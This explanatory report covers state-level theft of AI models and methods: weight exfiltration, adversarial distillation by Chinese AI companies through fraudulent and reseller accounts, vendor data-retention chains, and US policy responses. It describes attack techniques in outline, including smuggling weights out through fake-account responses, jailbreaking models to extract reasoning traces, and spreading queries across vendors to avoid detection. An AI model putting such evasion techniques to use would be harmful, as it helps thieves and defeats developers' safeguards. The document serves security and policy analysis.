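# State-level theft of AI capabilities and the security promises AI vendors can make to customers

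## What can be stolen from an AI company, and from whom

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Much of their value lies in information, which a thief can copy without taking the original. States, and companies that states tolerate, try to obtain this information by copying models' answers, breaking into computer systems and recruiting insiders. A vendor is any company that sells access to an AI model, whether it trained the model or only hosts it. Its customers are the organisations that buy that access and send the vendor their own data. An intruder trying to steal the model may also find customers' documents.

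### How a developer makes and serves a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units in many layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, stored as a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The model weights are the full set of final numbers, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

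The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build an AI model. They collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the base model using selected examples, people's ratings of its answers, and mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Assembling the data, staff and chips for a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

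To serve the model, the developer, or a company that has its permission, loads a copy of the weights onto servers. A customer's software sends a prompt (the question or instruction, with any attached files) through an application programming interface, or API. The servers run the prompt through the network and return an output, a step called inference. Inference doesn't change the weights, and the customer never receives them. But every data centre that answers requests must hold a copy of the weights, ready for use.

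### What a thief could take

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights, code or data out of the systems that hold them. Of the parts of an AI capability, weights need the least further work before a thief can use them. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, listed only two other requirements: computing power for inference (running the model), and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), while GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train. Those prices are for an older generation of models, but the gap between them explains why weights are attractive to steal. The thief avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The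 computing power needed ranges from perhaps a handful of servers for a small team of hackers to data centres for a public service with millions of users.

In 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps two, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The size of the weights gives some protection, because a frontier model takes up terabytes and a defender can watch for a transfer that large. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who works around this. The attacker, who has already taken over a model server, opens fake customer accounts and sends the weights out piece by piece, hidden in the responses to those accounts. A partial set of weights is worth far less than a complete one, so the attacker has to avoid detection until the last piece is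 out.

Thieves can also take a company's training methods and code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. To benefit from a stolen method, a thief needs chips, data and engineers able to carry it out, or a buyer who has them. The method can then improve every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which becomes outdated.

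Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the point with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. An adversary that had obtained the technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it went on to train. Stealing weights therefore suits a thief who wants a capability now, while stealing methods suits a state or company with its own AI industry.

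Methods are also harder to protect. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which most leading models rely, could leak through an overheard phone call. An employee authorized to read a design document can also steal a method by passing the document on.

Model outputs are the easiest asset to reach because they are for sale. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. It becomes adversarial when the student's owner breaks the provider's terms or deceives the provider to get the outputs. The student's owner needs a base model and the computing power to train it further, but the number of examples can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who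 fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000. Distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it requires a teacher that somebody else has already built.

AI developers also hold unpublished research results. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods. Someone who stole such a finding would need specialists to turn it into a working attack, but no training data and perhaps no model. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards. The findings should therefore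 become less valuable to steal as organisations adopt those standards, which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do in their own systems by mid-2027.

Customers' prompts, files and credentials are the easiest assets to steal and use. A draft contract or source code is useful to anyone who can read it. Credentials, such as passwords and API keys, let a thief run the model on the customer's account or enter any other systems they unlock. A developer can confine its weights to a limited number of secured servers, but every company that handles a customer's request holds customer data.

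### Where a customer's request travels

A business that buys AI through an application may have a contract with one company but send its text through five. The application builds the prompt, and a router or reseller passes it to a company that offers the model. An inference provider runs the model on machines it owns or rents, often from a cloud company. The model itself comes from the developer that trained it. Many requests skip a step or two, and one company can fill several of these roles.

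Published data policies show who can read which data. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* covers its AI code editor. AWS's *Data retention* covers Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud division sells other companies' models. OpenRouter gives access to models from many providers, and DigitalOcean is a cloud company that resells Anthropic's models.

| Step | What the company can read | What it may keep |
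|---|---|---|
| Application (Cursor) | Prompts, attached code, answers | File names and numerical representations of the code, if the customer indexes it; prompts and code too if the customer turns "Privacy Mode" off |
| Router (OpenRouter) | Prompts and answers, which it screens for child abuse material | Token counts and timings; text if the customer opts in, if screening flags it, or if the chosen model carries "safety retention" |
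| Inference provider (many, behind OpenRouter) | Prompts and answers | Anything from nothing to text that the provider may train on, according to its own policy |
| Cloud (AWS) | Prompts and answers, with human review for some models | Nothing in zero-retention mode; text for up to 30 days with Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Developer (Anthropic) | Nothing from Bedrock; prompts and answers that DigitalOcean forwards | From DigitalOcean, nothing after answering, save for legal duties and abuse; text for 30 days with Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |

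These policies deal mostly with storing data rather than reading it. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a setting or contract term under which the vendor promises not to store prompts and outputs after answering. The servers ordinarily still have to process the text in readable form, so an intruder on a server processing requests could read them even if nobody stores them. OpenRouter's screening also covers ZDR traffic, which requires reading it.

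Even when customers bring their own API key, Cursor routes their requests through its own servers, because it assembles the final prompt there. Each company in the chain also has its own suppliers. Cursor has listed AWS as seeing and storing code data, and Cloudflare and Microsoft Azure as seeing it. When a request through OpenRouter uses a search engine or another outside tool, the tool owner's policy applies to the text the tool receives.

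AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS places a copy of each developer's software in accounts that AWS owns and the developer cannot enter. Anthropic therefore cannot read a Bedrock customer's prompts. But this arrangement also means that a second company holds the model, so a thief could try to steal the weights from AWS as well as from Anthropic.

Retention depends on the model as much as on the vendor. A Bedrock customer that has chosen zero retention cannot call the Fable models without a special exemption. *AI Privacy*, the policy of another code editor, Zed, makes a similar exception for models whose developer insists on keeping text for safety purposes. The terms also change. Under an earlier version of the AWS documentation, customers of certain models had to let AWS share their data with the developer. AWS now reviews the data itself and does not share it.

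### Who counts as a state-level attacker

A state-level attacker has the money, skill, patience and legal cover of a capable government. RAND sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity". The third class includes renowned criminal groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, as well as insiders, who have less money but more access. State-level operations begin with the fourth class, in which 100 people from different fields work for a year with up to $10 million and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 of these operations a year. The fifth class covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

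These classes describe an attacker's means, regardless of who employs the attacker. When an intelligence service runs its own operation, the government picks the target, pays the staff and shields them from prosecution. When a private contractor works on a state's orders, the operation is state-level if the state also provides infrastructure and protection. Without that support, the contractor may be no stronger than a criminal group. A private company that copies a foreign competitor with its government's knowledge is further removed from the state, because a government can know about the copying without ordering it or providing resources.

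The best-documented accusation against companies of this kind comes from three American security agencies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That wording does not allege that the government directed the extraction. The routes the agencies describe, such as proxies, resold access and shared premium subscriptions, require money and persistence but not an intelligence service's secret tools.

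"State-sponsored" is a looser term than "state-level". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes an earlier policy in which Anthropic aimed to protect weights against "state-sponsored programs that use broad-based and non-targeted techniques", in the same list as hacktivists and criminal hackers. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard for "state-level adversaries". A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a defence against state-sponsored hackers without promising any protection from an intelligence service that had specifically targeted it.

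Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Security Priorities*, arguing that AI developers face threats from states that no single company can address. Some of the authors work for a firm that sells security services to these developers, an interest they disclose. The claim is still plausible, because only governments can provide several of the remedies they recommend, including deterrence and the sharing of classified intelligence.

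### Stealing a capability and misusing a model

A paying user who gets a model to write malicious code has misused the model but not stolen it. The developer still controls the capability and can close the user's account, which would not stop someone running a copy of the weights or a student model with the same skills. RAND's study of theft excluded misuse of legitimate APIs.

Adversarial distillation is a borderline case of theft because it goes through ordinary accounts, and whether it counts depends on how the buyer uses the outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and refine its internal software, and that it also distilled reasoning and software engineering skills from Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model. The first was use of a product, whether or not the terms allowed it, while the second moved a capability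 into a competitor's product. Both can reach the vendor as programming requests from paying accounts, so a vendor that wants to tell them apart has to examine what its customers send or how they send it.

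## Why governments treat the theft as a national security matter

American officials treat the copying of AI models as a national security matter, whereas companies usually settle other product-copying disputes in court without the intelligence services taking an interest. The officials' argument combines five claims. The models have military, intelligence and cyber uses. They cost far more to create than to copy. A copy can run without the original's safeguards. The developer suffers only part of the damage from a theft, so it spends too little on prevention. A private company can't hold off a capable state by itself. The claim about cost alone would be a reason to tighten commercial law, but not to involve the NSA.

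### Military and intelligence uses

The American government is itself a customer for frontier models, and it worries about its suppliers' security as other customers do. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or substantially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval.

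The best public evidence on the Chinese side comes from purchasing records. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also cites a study of nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contracts, which found that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives commercial technology regular routes into the armed forces. The contracts show that the Chinese military buys DeepSeek-based systems, but not that anything DeepSeek took from American models made those systems better.

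Civilian and military uses of AI overlap most in cybersecurity, because a model that helps a customer find and fix flaws in its software can find the same flaws for an attacker. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, said in CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that whoever copies the behaviour of a model that has learned to reason about security gaps also copies that skill.

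Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional hearing in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Some American commentary assumes that Beijing is racing towards AGI. If Chan is right, a thief working for Beijing may care less about having the world's best model than about having one good enough for a particular job.

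### The cost of copying

Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman sponsoring a bill on distillation, suspects that China is deliberately following the United States. In CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), he described a strategy of staying six to twelve months behind, copying for "5 to 10% of the spend", and overtaking once the American market falters. The percentages are his own estimate.

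Stolen weights reproduce the original model exactly, but the gains from distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", are less certain. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned, and do not always improve it. Distillation may also contribute little to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who has led the accusations against Chinese companies, accepts that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

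A stolen model also becomes outdated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Many of these Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. If a free model will match the stolen one within a year, the theft gives the thief only a short head start. But *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that copying probably keeps the gap so steady, since independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular lag.

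That inference is weak, because a lasting chip shortage or learning from published American research could also keep Chinese developers a constant distance behind. Just Security attributes the gap partly to America's advantage in computing power. But the objection is also flawed, because if copying helps open-weight models keep up, their progress is not evidence that copying does little harm. Seven months is also a long time for some purposes. An intelligence service that gets a better tool for finding software flaws can use it to break into systems now and stay inside after the tool is out of date.

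Chips are the other constraint, because a thief without them can't offer a stolen model to a whole economy. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which Just Security cites, put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. Large-scale distillation also takes substantial computing power, a point IAPS credits to Anthropic, one of the companies complaining of distillation.

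This objection is strong against fears of a sudden economic reversal but weak against fears of espionage, since RAND estimates that a small team of hackers might need only a handful of servers. Chinese buyers also obtain large volumes of advanced AI chips lawfully and others through smuggling networks, according to *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). In January 2026 the Trump administration eased the export rules for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips, replacing a presumption that it would refuse sales to Chinese commercial buyers with case-by-case review. As China buys more chips, the shortage offers less protection against the use of a stolen model.

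### Unreleased work

Theft is most valuable where no public model or paper offers a substitute. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, which predates the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, therefore focuses on models that developers are still testing or use only for their own research, rather than on products such as ChatGPT. It warns that Chinese hackers who target these models could learn more about them than American security officials know. That warning still applies, although the article's capability figures are long out of date.

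The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are an example of what such models can produce. According to their joint statement, the companies reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They have also tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates might help a competitor work out what kind of model the search required.

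The findings lose their value to a thief only as organisations replace their cryptography, which is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI know what is wrong and are hurrying, but even they will need months. Organisations that know less may well take longer. The model that found the weaknesses may be worth more to a thief than the findings, since the thief could use it to look for others.

Evidence about how a developer works can be sensitive too. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, received internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

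Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and this kind of secrecy keeps them from examining undisclosed attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy only gives defenders time, and it is worthwhile only if they use that time to change their systems. The METR redactions also mean that outsiders, including the businesses that depend on Anthropic, have to accept part of METR's conclusion without seeing the strongest evidence for it.

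### Copies without safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. A model copied through distillation may lose these refusals by accident. Just Security points to research suggesting that a student model can acquire much of its teacher's ability while keeping weaker restraints.

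The lack of safeguards in a copied model matters less for a state's own use than officials sometimes imply. A government with a capable AI industry can train an unrestricted model itself, and its intelligence service is unlikely to accept one that refuses orders. The danger grows when the copier publishes the model, because criminals and poorer states then get one they could not have built or stolen.

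Publishing a copied model can also bring it back to American businesses. In April 2026 the chairs of two House committees announced a joint inquiry into Chinese models. CyberScoop reports that its subjects include the release of "stolen capabilities" as open-weight models and the use of Chinese models in products that hundreds of thousands of American programmers and engineers rely on. A customer could therefore be using a distilled copy of an American model without knowing it.

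### The developer's share of the loss

A developer whose model weights are stolen loses sales and some of its lead, but it doesn't pay for the damage if someone uses the stolen model to attack a hospital network. A company that weighs the cost of security only against its own likely losses will spend less on it than the public would want. Just Security therefore argues that the government has a security interest separate from the developers' interest in their property.

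The economic logic is sound, but there is little direct evidence that developers spend too little on security. In testimony, Mahmood called the present protection of model weights "likely insufficient" and quoted Anthropic's chief information security officer, who estimated in 2023 that almost half of their working time went to protecting the weights. Neither remark measures what developers spend or should spend. The conflict of interest is clearer in distillation, where suspicious accounts often belong to paying customers and stricter identity checks deter honest ones.

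Developers could also benefit from having copying described as a national security threat. They have pressed policymakers to make copying harder, and restrictions on Chinese companies would burden cheaper competitors. Moonshot AI, for example, advertises low prices for its Kimi K3 model. In July 2026, Kratsios accused the company of building that model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Critics also say that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing and code, mostly without permission or payment, and plaintiffs in several lawsuits make the same complaint.

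The charge of hypocrisy is a good reason to doubt that AI developers deserve special sympathy, but it barely weakens the security claim, because an attack that uses a copied model does the same damage whoever wrote the original training data. The developers' interest in the outcome matters more in judging the evidence, because they supplied much of it. The White House has since made accusations on its own authority, as have the NSA, CISA and FBI in a joint advisory of 8 September 2026. But according to CyberScoop, Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew what Moonshot had done. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours action against the Chinese companies, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any one laboratory's work. There is considerably better evidence that large copying campaigns took place than that they explain China's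 progress.

### What a company cannot do alone

In its June memorandum, the White House gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include intelligence about attackers, joint exercises in which specialists attack a company's systems to find gaps, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. They may also include joint security research that the private sector "cannot undertake alone".

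Mahmood illustrates the imbalance with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into major American broadband providers to spy on politicians and intelligence agencies. An AI developer can hire excellent engineers, but it can't intercept a foreign service's communications to learn its plans, or impose sanctions afterwards. A government can tell a developer more about its attackers and punish some of them, but it has not reliably kept them out of its own networks. The Cipher Brief lists the US State Department among the recent victims of Chinese hackers, alongside Microsoft and the telephone companies.

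AI developers could detect fraudulent accounts sooner if they shared what they were seeing, but they are competitors, and their lawyers worry that sharing information could breach American antitrust law. Just Security cites an April 2026 report that this uncertainty was limiting exchanges even within the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission settled a similar worry by stating that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. A similar statement for AI would take little effort and would not restrict anyone's research.

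Vetting has greater drawbacks. About 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American laboratories and research institutions took their first degrees in China, according to figures that Mahmood presents as a security risk. American developers could lose many of these researchers if they treated Chinese origin as grounds for suspicion. Losing them could slow American research, which would shrink the lead that the vetting was meant to protect.

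### Washington's response

In an investigation published on 16 April 2026, the House Select Committee on China found that China buys chips both lawfully and unlawfully, remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite restrictions, and extracts capabilities from American AI developers "through industrial-scale fraud". In *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026), the committee promoted four bills, all about chips, the machines that make them or access to cloud computing. It apparently sees control of hardware as the United States' strongest tool, even against the copying of software.

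A week later, on 23 April, Kratsios issued NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal departments entitled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". It accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, together with jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Just Security sets out what the memorandum commits the administration to do:

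- share information with American AI companies about the campaigns, including the tactics and the actors involved;
- help those companies coordinate their defences;
- develop best practices with industry for detecting and countering distillation;
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

None of this penalizes anyone. A second IAPS memo on *AI Distillation Attacks* called on the administration to add specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

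A bill in Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would go further. It was introduced in the House on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker The Lobby (2026). As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks" or supply the fraudulent accounts for them. The department would publish a list of the attackers. A committee of officials would then decide whether to add offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The President could also freeze their American assets. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated the cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

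Under the bill as introduced, a foreign company commits an extraction attack if it takes a closed model's capabilities to train another model and does so by bypassing access controls, using false credentials or just breaking terms of service that forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries. The company does not have to be Chinese or Russian, because the bill counts any foreign entity that attempts an extraction attack as an "entity of concern". A French start-up that used its own paid account to train a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could in principle appear on the public list alongside DeepSeek.

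Critics object mainly to the bill's reliance on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. A Taiwanese news article by 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports a proposal that the bill cover only cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It also reports calls for a public summary of the evidence behind each listing and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. With these changes, the bill would still cover the campaigns that prompted it, since fraudulent accounts are central to the accusations.

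The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Washington to pass it and to add the Chinese laboratories involved to the Entity List. Listing may not deter them much. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping China modernise its military, yet the September 2026 advisory names Z.AI among the companies extracting data from American models. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have also set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

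In October two members of the House proposed a milder measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of models and data, as CyberScoop points out.

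### Beyond Washington

On 24 April the State Department reportedly raised the accusation with the Chinese government in a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Just Security argues that Beijing and Chinese laboratories would find the accusation harder to dismiss if the US government published an assessment, because the case now rests on disclosures by the companies that complain of copying. China also has the means to retaliate. It has already restricted exports of critical minerals, and the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Washington therefore has a reason to impose penalties in stages and to say what would lead it to lift each one.

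British MPs have warned of a different danger, that of losing access to foreign technology. After the US administration restricted access to Anthropic's latest models by an export control order in June 2026, the House of Commons science committee cited the decision as evidence of how exposed Britain is. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the committee advised that Britain can't rely on its allies to guarantee its access to technology. British scientists could lose important AI, space and quantum systems "at a whim", the MPs warned in a report covered by Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026), and they asked ministers for an overarching plan to reduce the dependence. The committee doesn't speak for the British government or British business, but any foreign customer of an American developer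 has the same exposure. Treating a model more firmly as a security asset gives Washington more reason to decide who abroad may use it.

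## Copying a model through ordinary accounts

Distillation is the copying that prompted the White House memorandum and the bills in Congress. The copier sends the developer requests that arrive mixed in with everyone else's, and does not need to break in.

### From prompts to a trained student

"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the 2015 method, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities, including those of the words the teacher didn't choose. Commercial APIs don't reveal enough for this, so a copier has only the text of the answers. For a prompt x and an answer made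 of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability the student gives to each token. The sum falls as the student comes to find the teacher's answer likely.

Whoever copies a model first needs prompts that exercise the skill they want. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, puts a typical collection at around a million prompts and says finding good ones is often the hardest part. Some companies use their own customers' conversations as prompts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the electronics company Xiaomi saved sessions from its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude.

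Next the copier collects the model's answers, preferably with the reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes before it answers. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without these traces. American developers hide or summarise them for this reason, and copiers try to trick the models into writing them out. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests on Claude, each using a different technique. Anthropic blocked the vast majority, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

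The copier then filters what it has collected, removing duplicates and errors. Software can check many mathematical and programming answers, but answers in other subjects need a capable model to judge them, and the teacher can do this too. Over ten days in June 2026, Zhipu (Z.AI) used 770,609 exchanges with Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already captured.

Finally, the student trains on the remaining examples, usually before a long period of reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes how the teacher can help at this stage by grading the student's attempts. Checking a sum is easy, but judging whether a student has correctly translated a whole codebase into another programming language takes a very capable grader.

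Distillation works best for habits of reasoning, and for subjects where the student's owner has no training programme of its own. Lambert gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A follower would be able to start from a first batch of a frontier model's answers. The student can also pick up things its owner didn't want. Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude because they have learned from text where that name kept appearing.

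The benefits of reinforcement learning are harder to copy because the student has to learn from its own attempts, which a teacher's answers can't replace. Producing those attempts uses most of the computing power. Researchers on open projects have also struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and often a smaller model works best. Anthropic is more worried that copied reasoning carries over to other subjects. In its own research, a distilled model gained dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic doesn't describe the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

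### Why the copier looks like a customer

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Many Chinese programmers and researchers still want access, and resellers supply it. These resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", hold large numbers of accounts and use them to forward customers' requests. The top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms has completed more than 50,000 transactions, according to CNAS. Another reseller, CloseAI, says its clients include Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses.

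Resellers open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with unrelated ones. The same account could therefore carry a student's request to translate an essay and a laboratory's requests for training data.

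CNAS sorts the clues available to a vendor into four kinds: the content of the prompts, who holds the account, where the traffic comes from and how the account is used over time. A reseller can disguise the last three but not the prompts, which the model has to process. A copier can still divide the prompts among several vendors. If a laboratory queries GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, each company sees only part of the campaign. Amazon's promise not to show customers' prompts to model developers also protects the copier. Routers such as OpenRouter further obscure the user's identity by presenting their own credentials in place of the user's.

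Some of the requests used to copy a model come from real customers, so they would look genuine. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved answers for training. Moonshot's customers believed its Kimi model was answering them. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, got part of its data by buying transcripts that intermediaries had recorded from their users. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to itself. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to harvest conversations.

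### What the developers have disclosed

OpenAI began raising the problem privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. A Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026) says OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences. Just Security adds that OpenAI attributed these methods to DeepSeek's employees. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but didn't name a culprit.

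On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic in February 2026 | Exchanges reported by Anthropic in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
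| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to requests. Some of the DeepSeek accounts led to individual researchers, and the technical data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to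 the new model within 24 hours.

These details make it hard to dismiss the accusations as guesswork, although outsiders can't see the records and have to trust Anthropic's reading of them. The totals are harder to interpret because they leave out campaigns that Anthropic missed and include exchanges that never became training examples. Most of Zhipu's exchanges, for instance, were used to clean data.

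### The advisory of 8 September 2026

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.AI, of taking billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Besides transfer stations, they say, the companies used the AI vendors' own APIs, cloud companies, and aggregators that strip out user information. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. When a vendor blocks one pathway, their systems automatically switch to another.

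SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government is "likely" aware of the copying. The claim is a plausible inference. CNAS cites a congressional finding that CloseAI and another large operator send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which Chinese law obliges to cooperate with the security services. The government could therefore find out about the copying fairly easily, though this doesn't show that it has.

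The agencies recommend that American AI companies take three immediate actions. These are to look for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, to alter the answers sent to suspected copiers, without telling them, so that the answers are less useful as training data, and to share information among developers, cloud companies and aggregators. Altering answers secretly could also affect honest customers whom a vendor wrongly suspects.

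The dates in the section on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available by then. Among the others, Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July.

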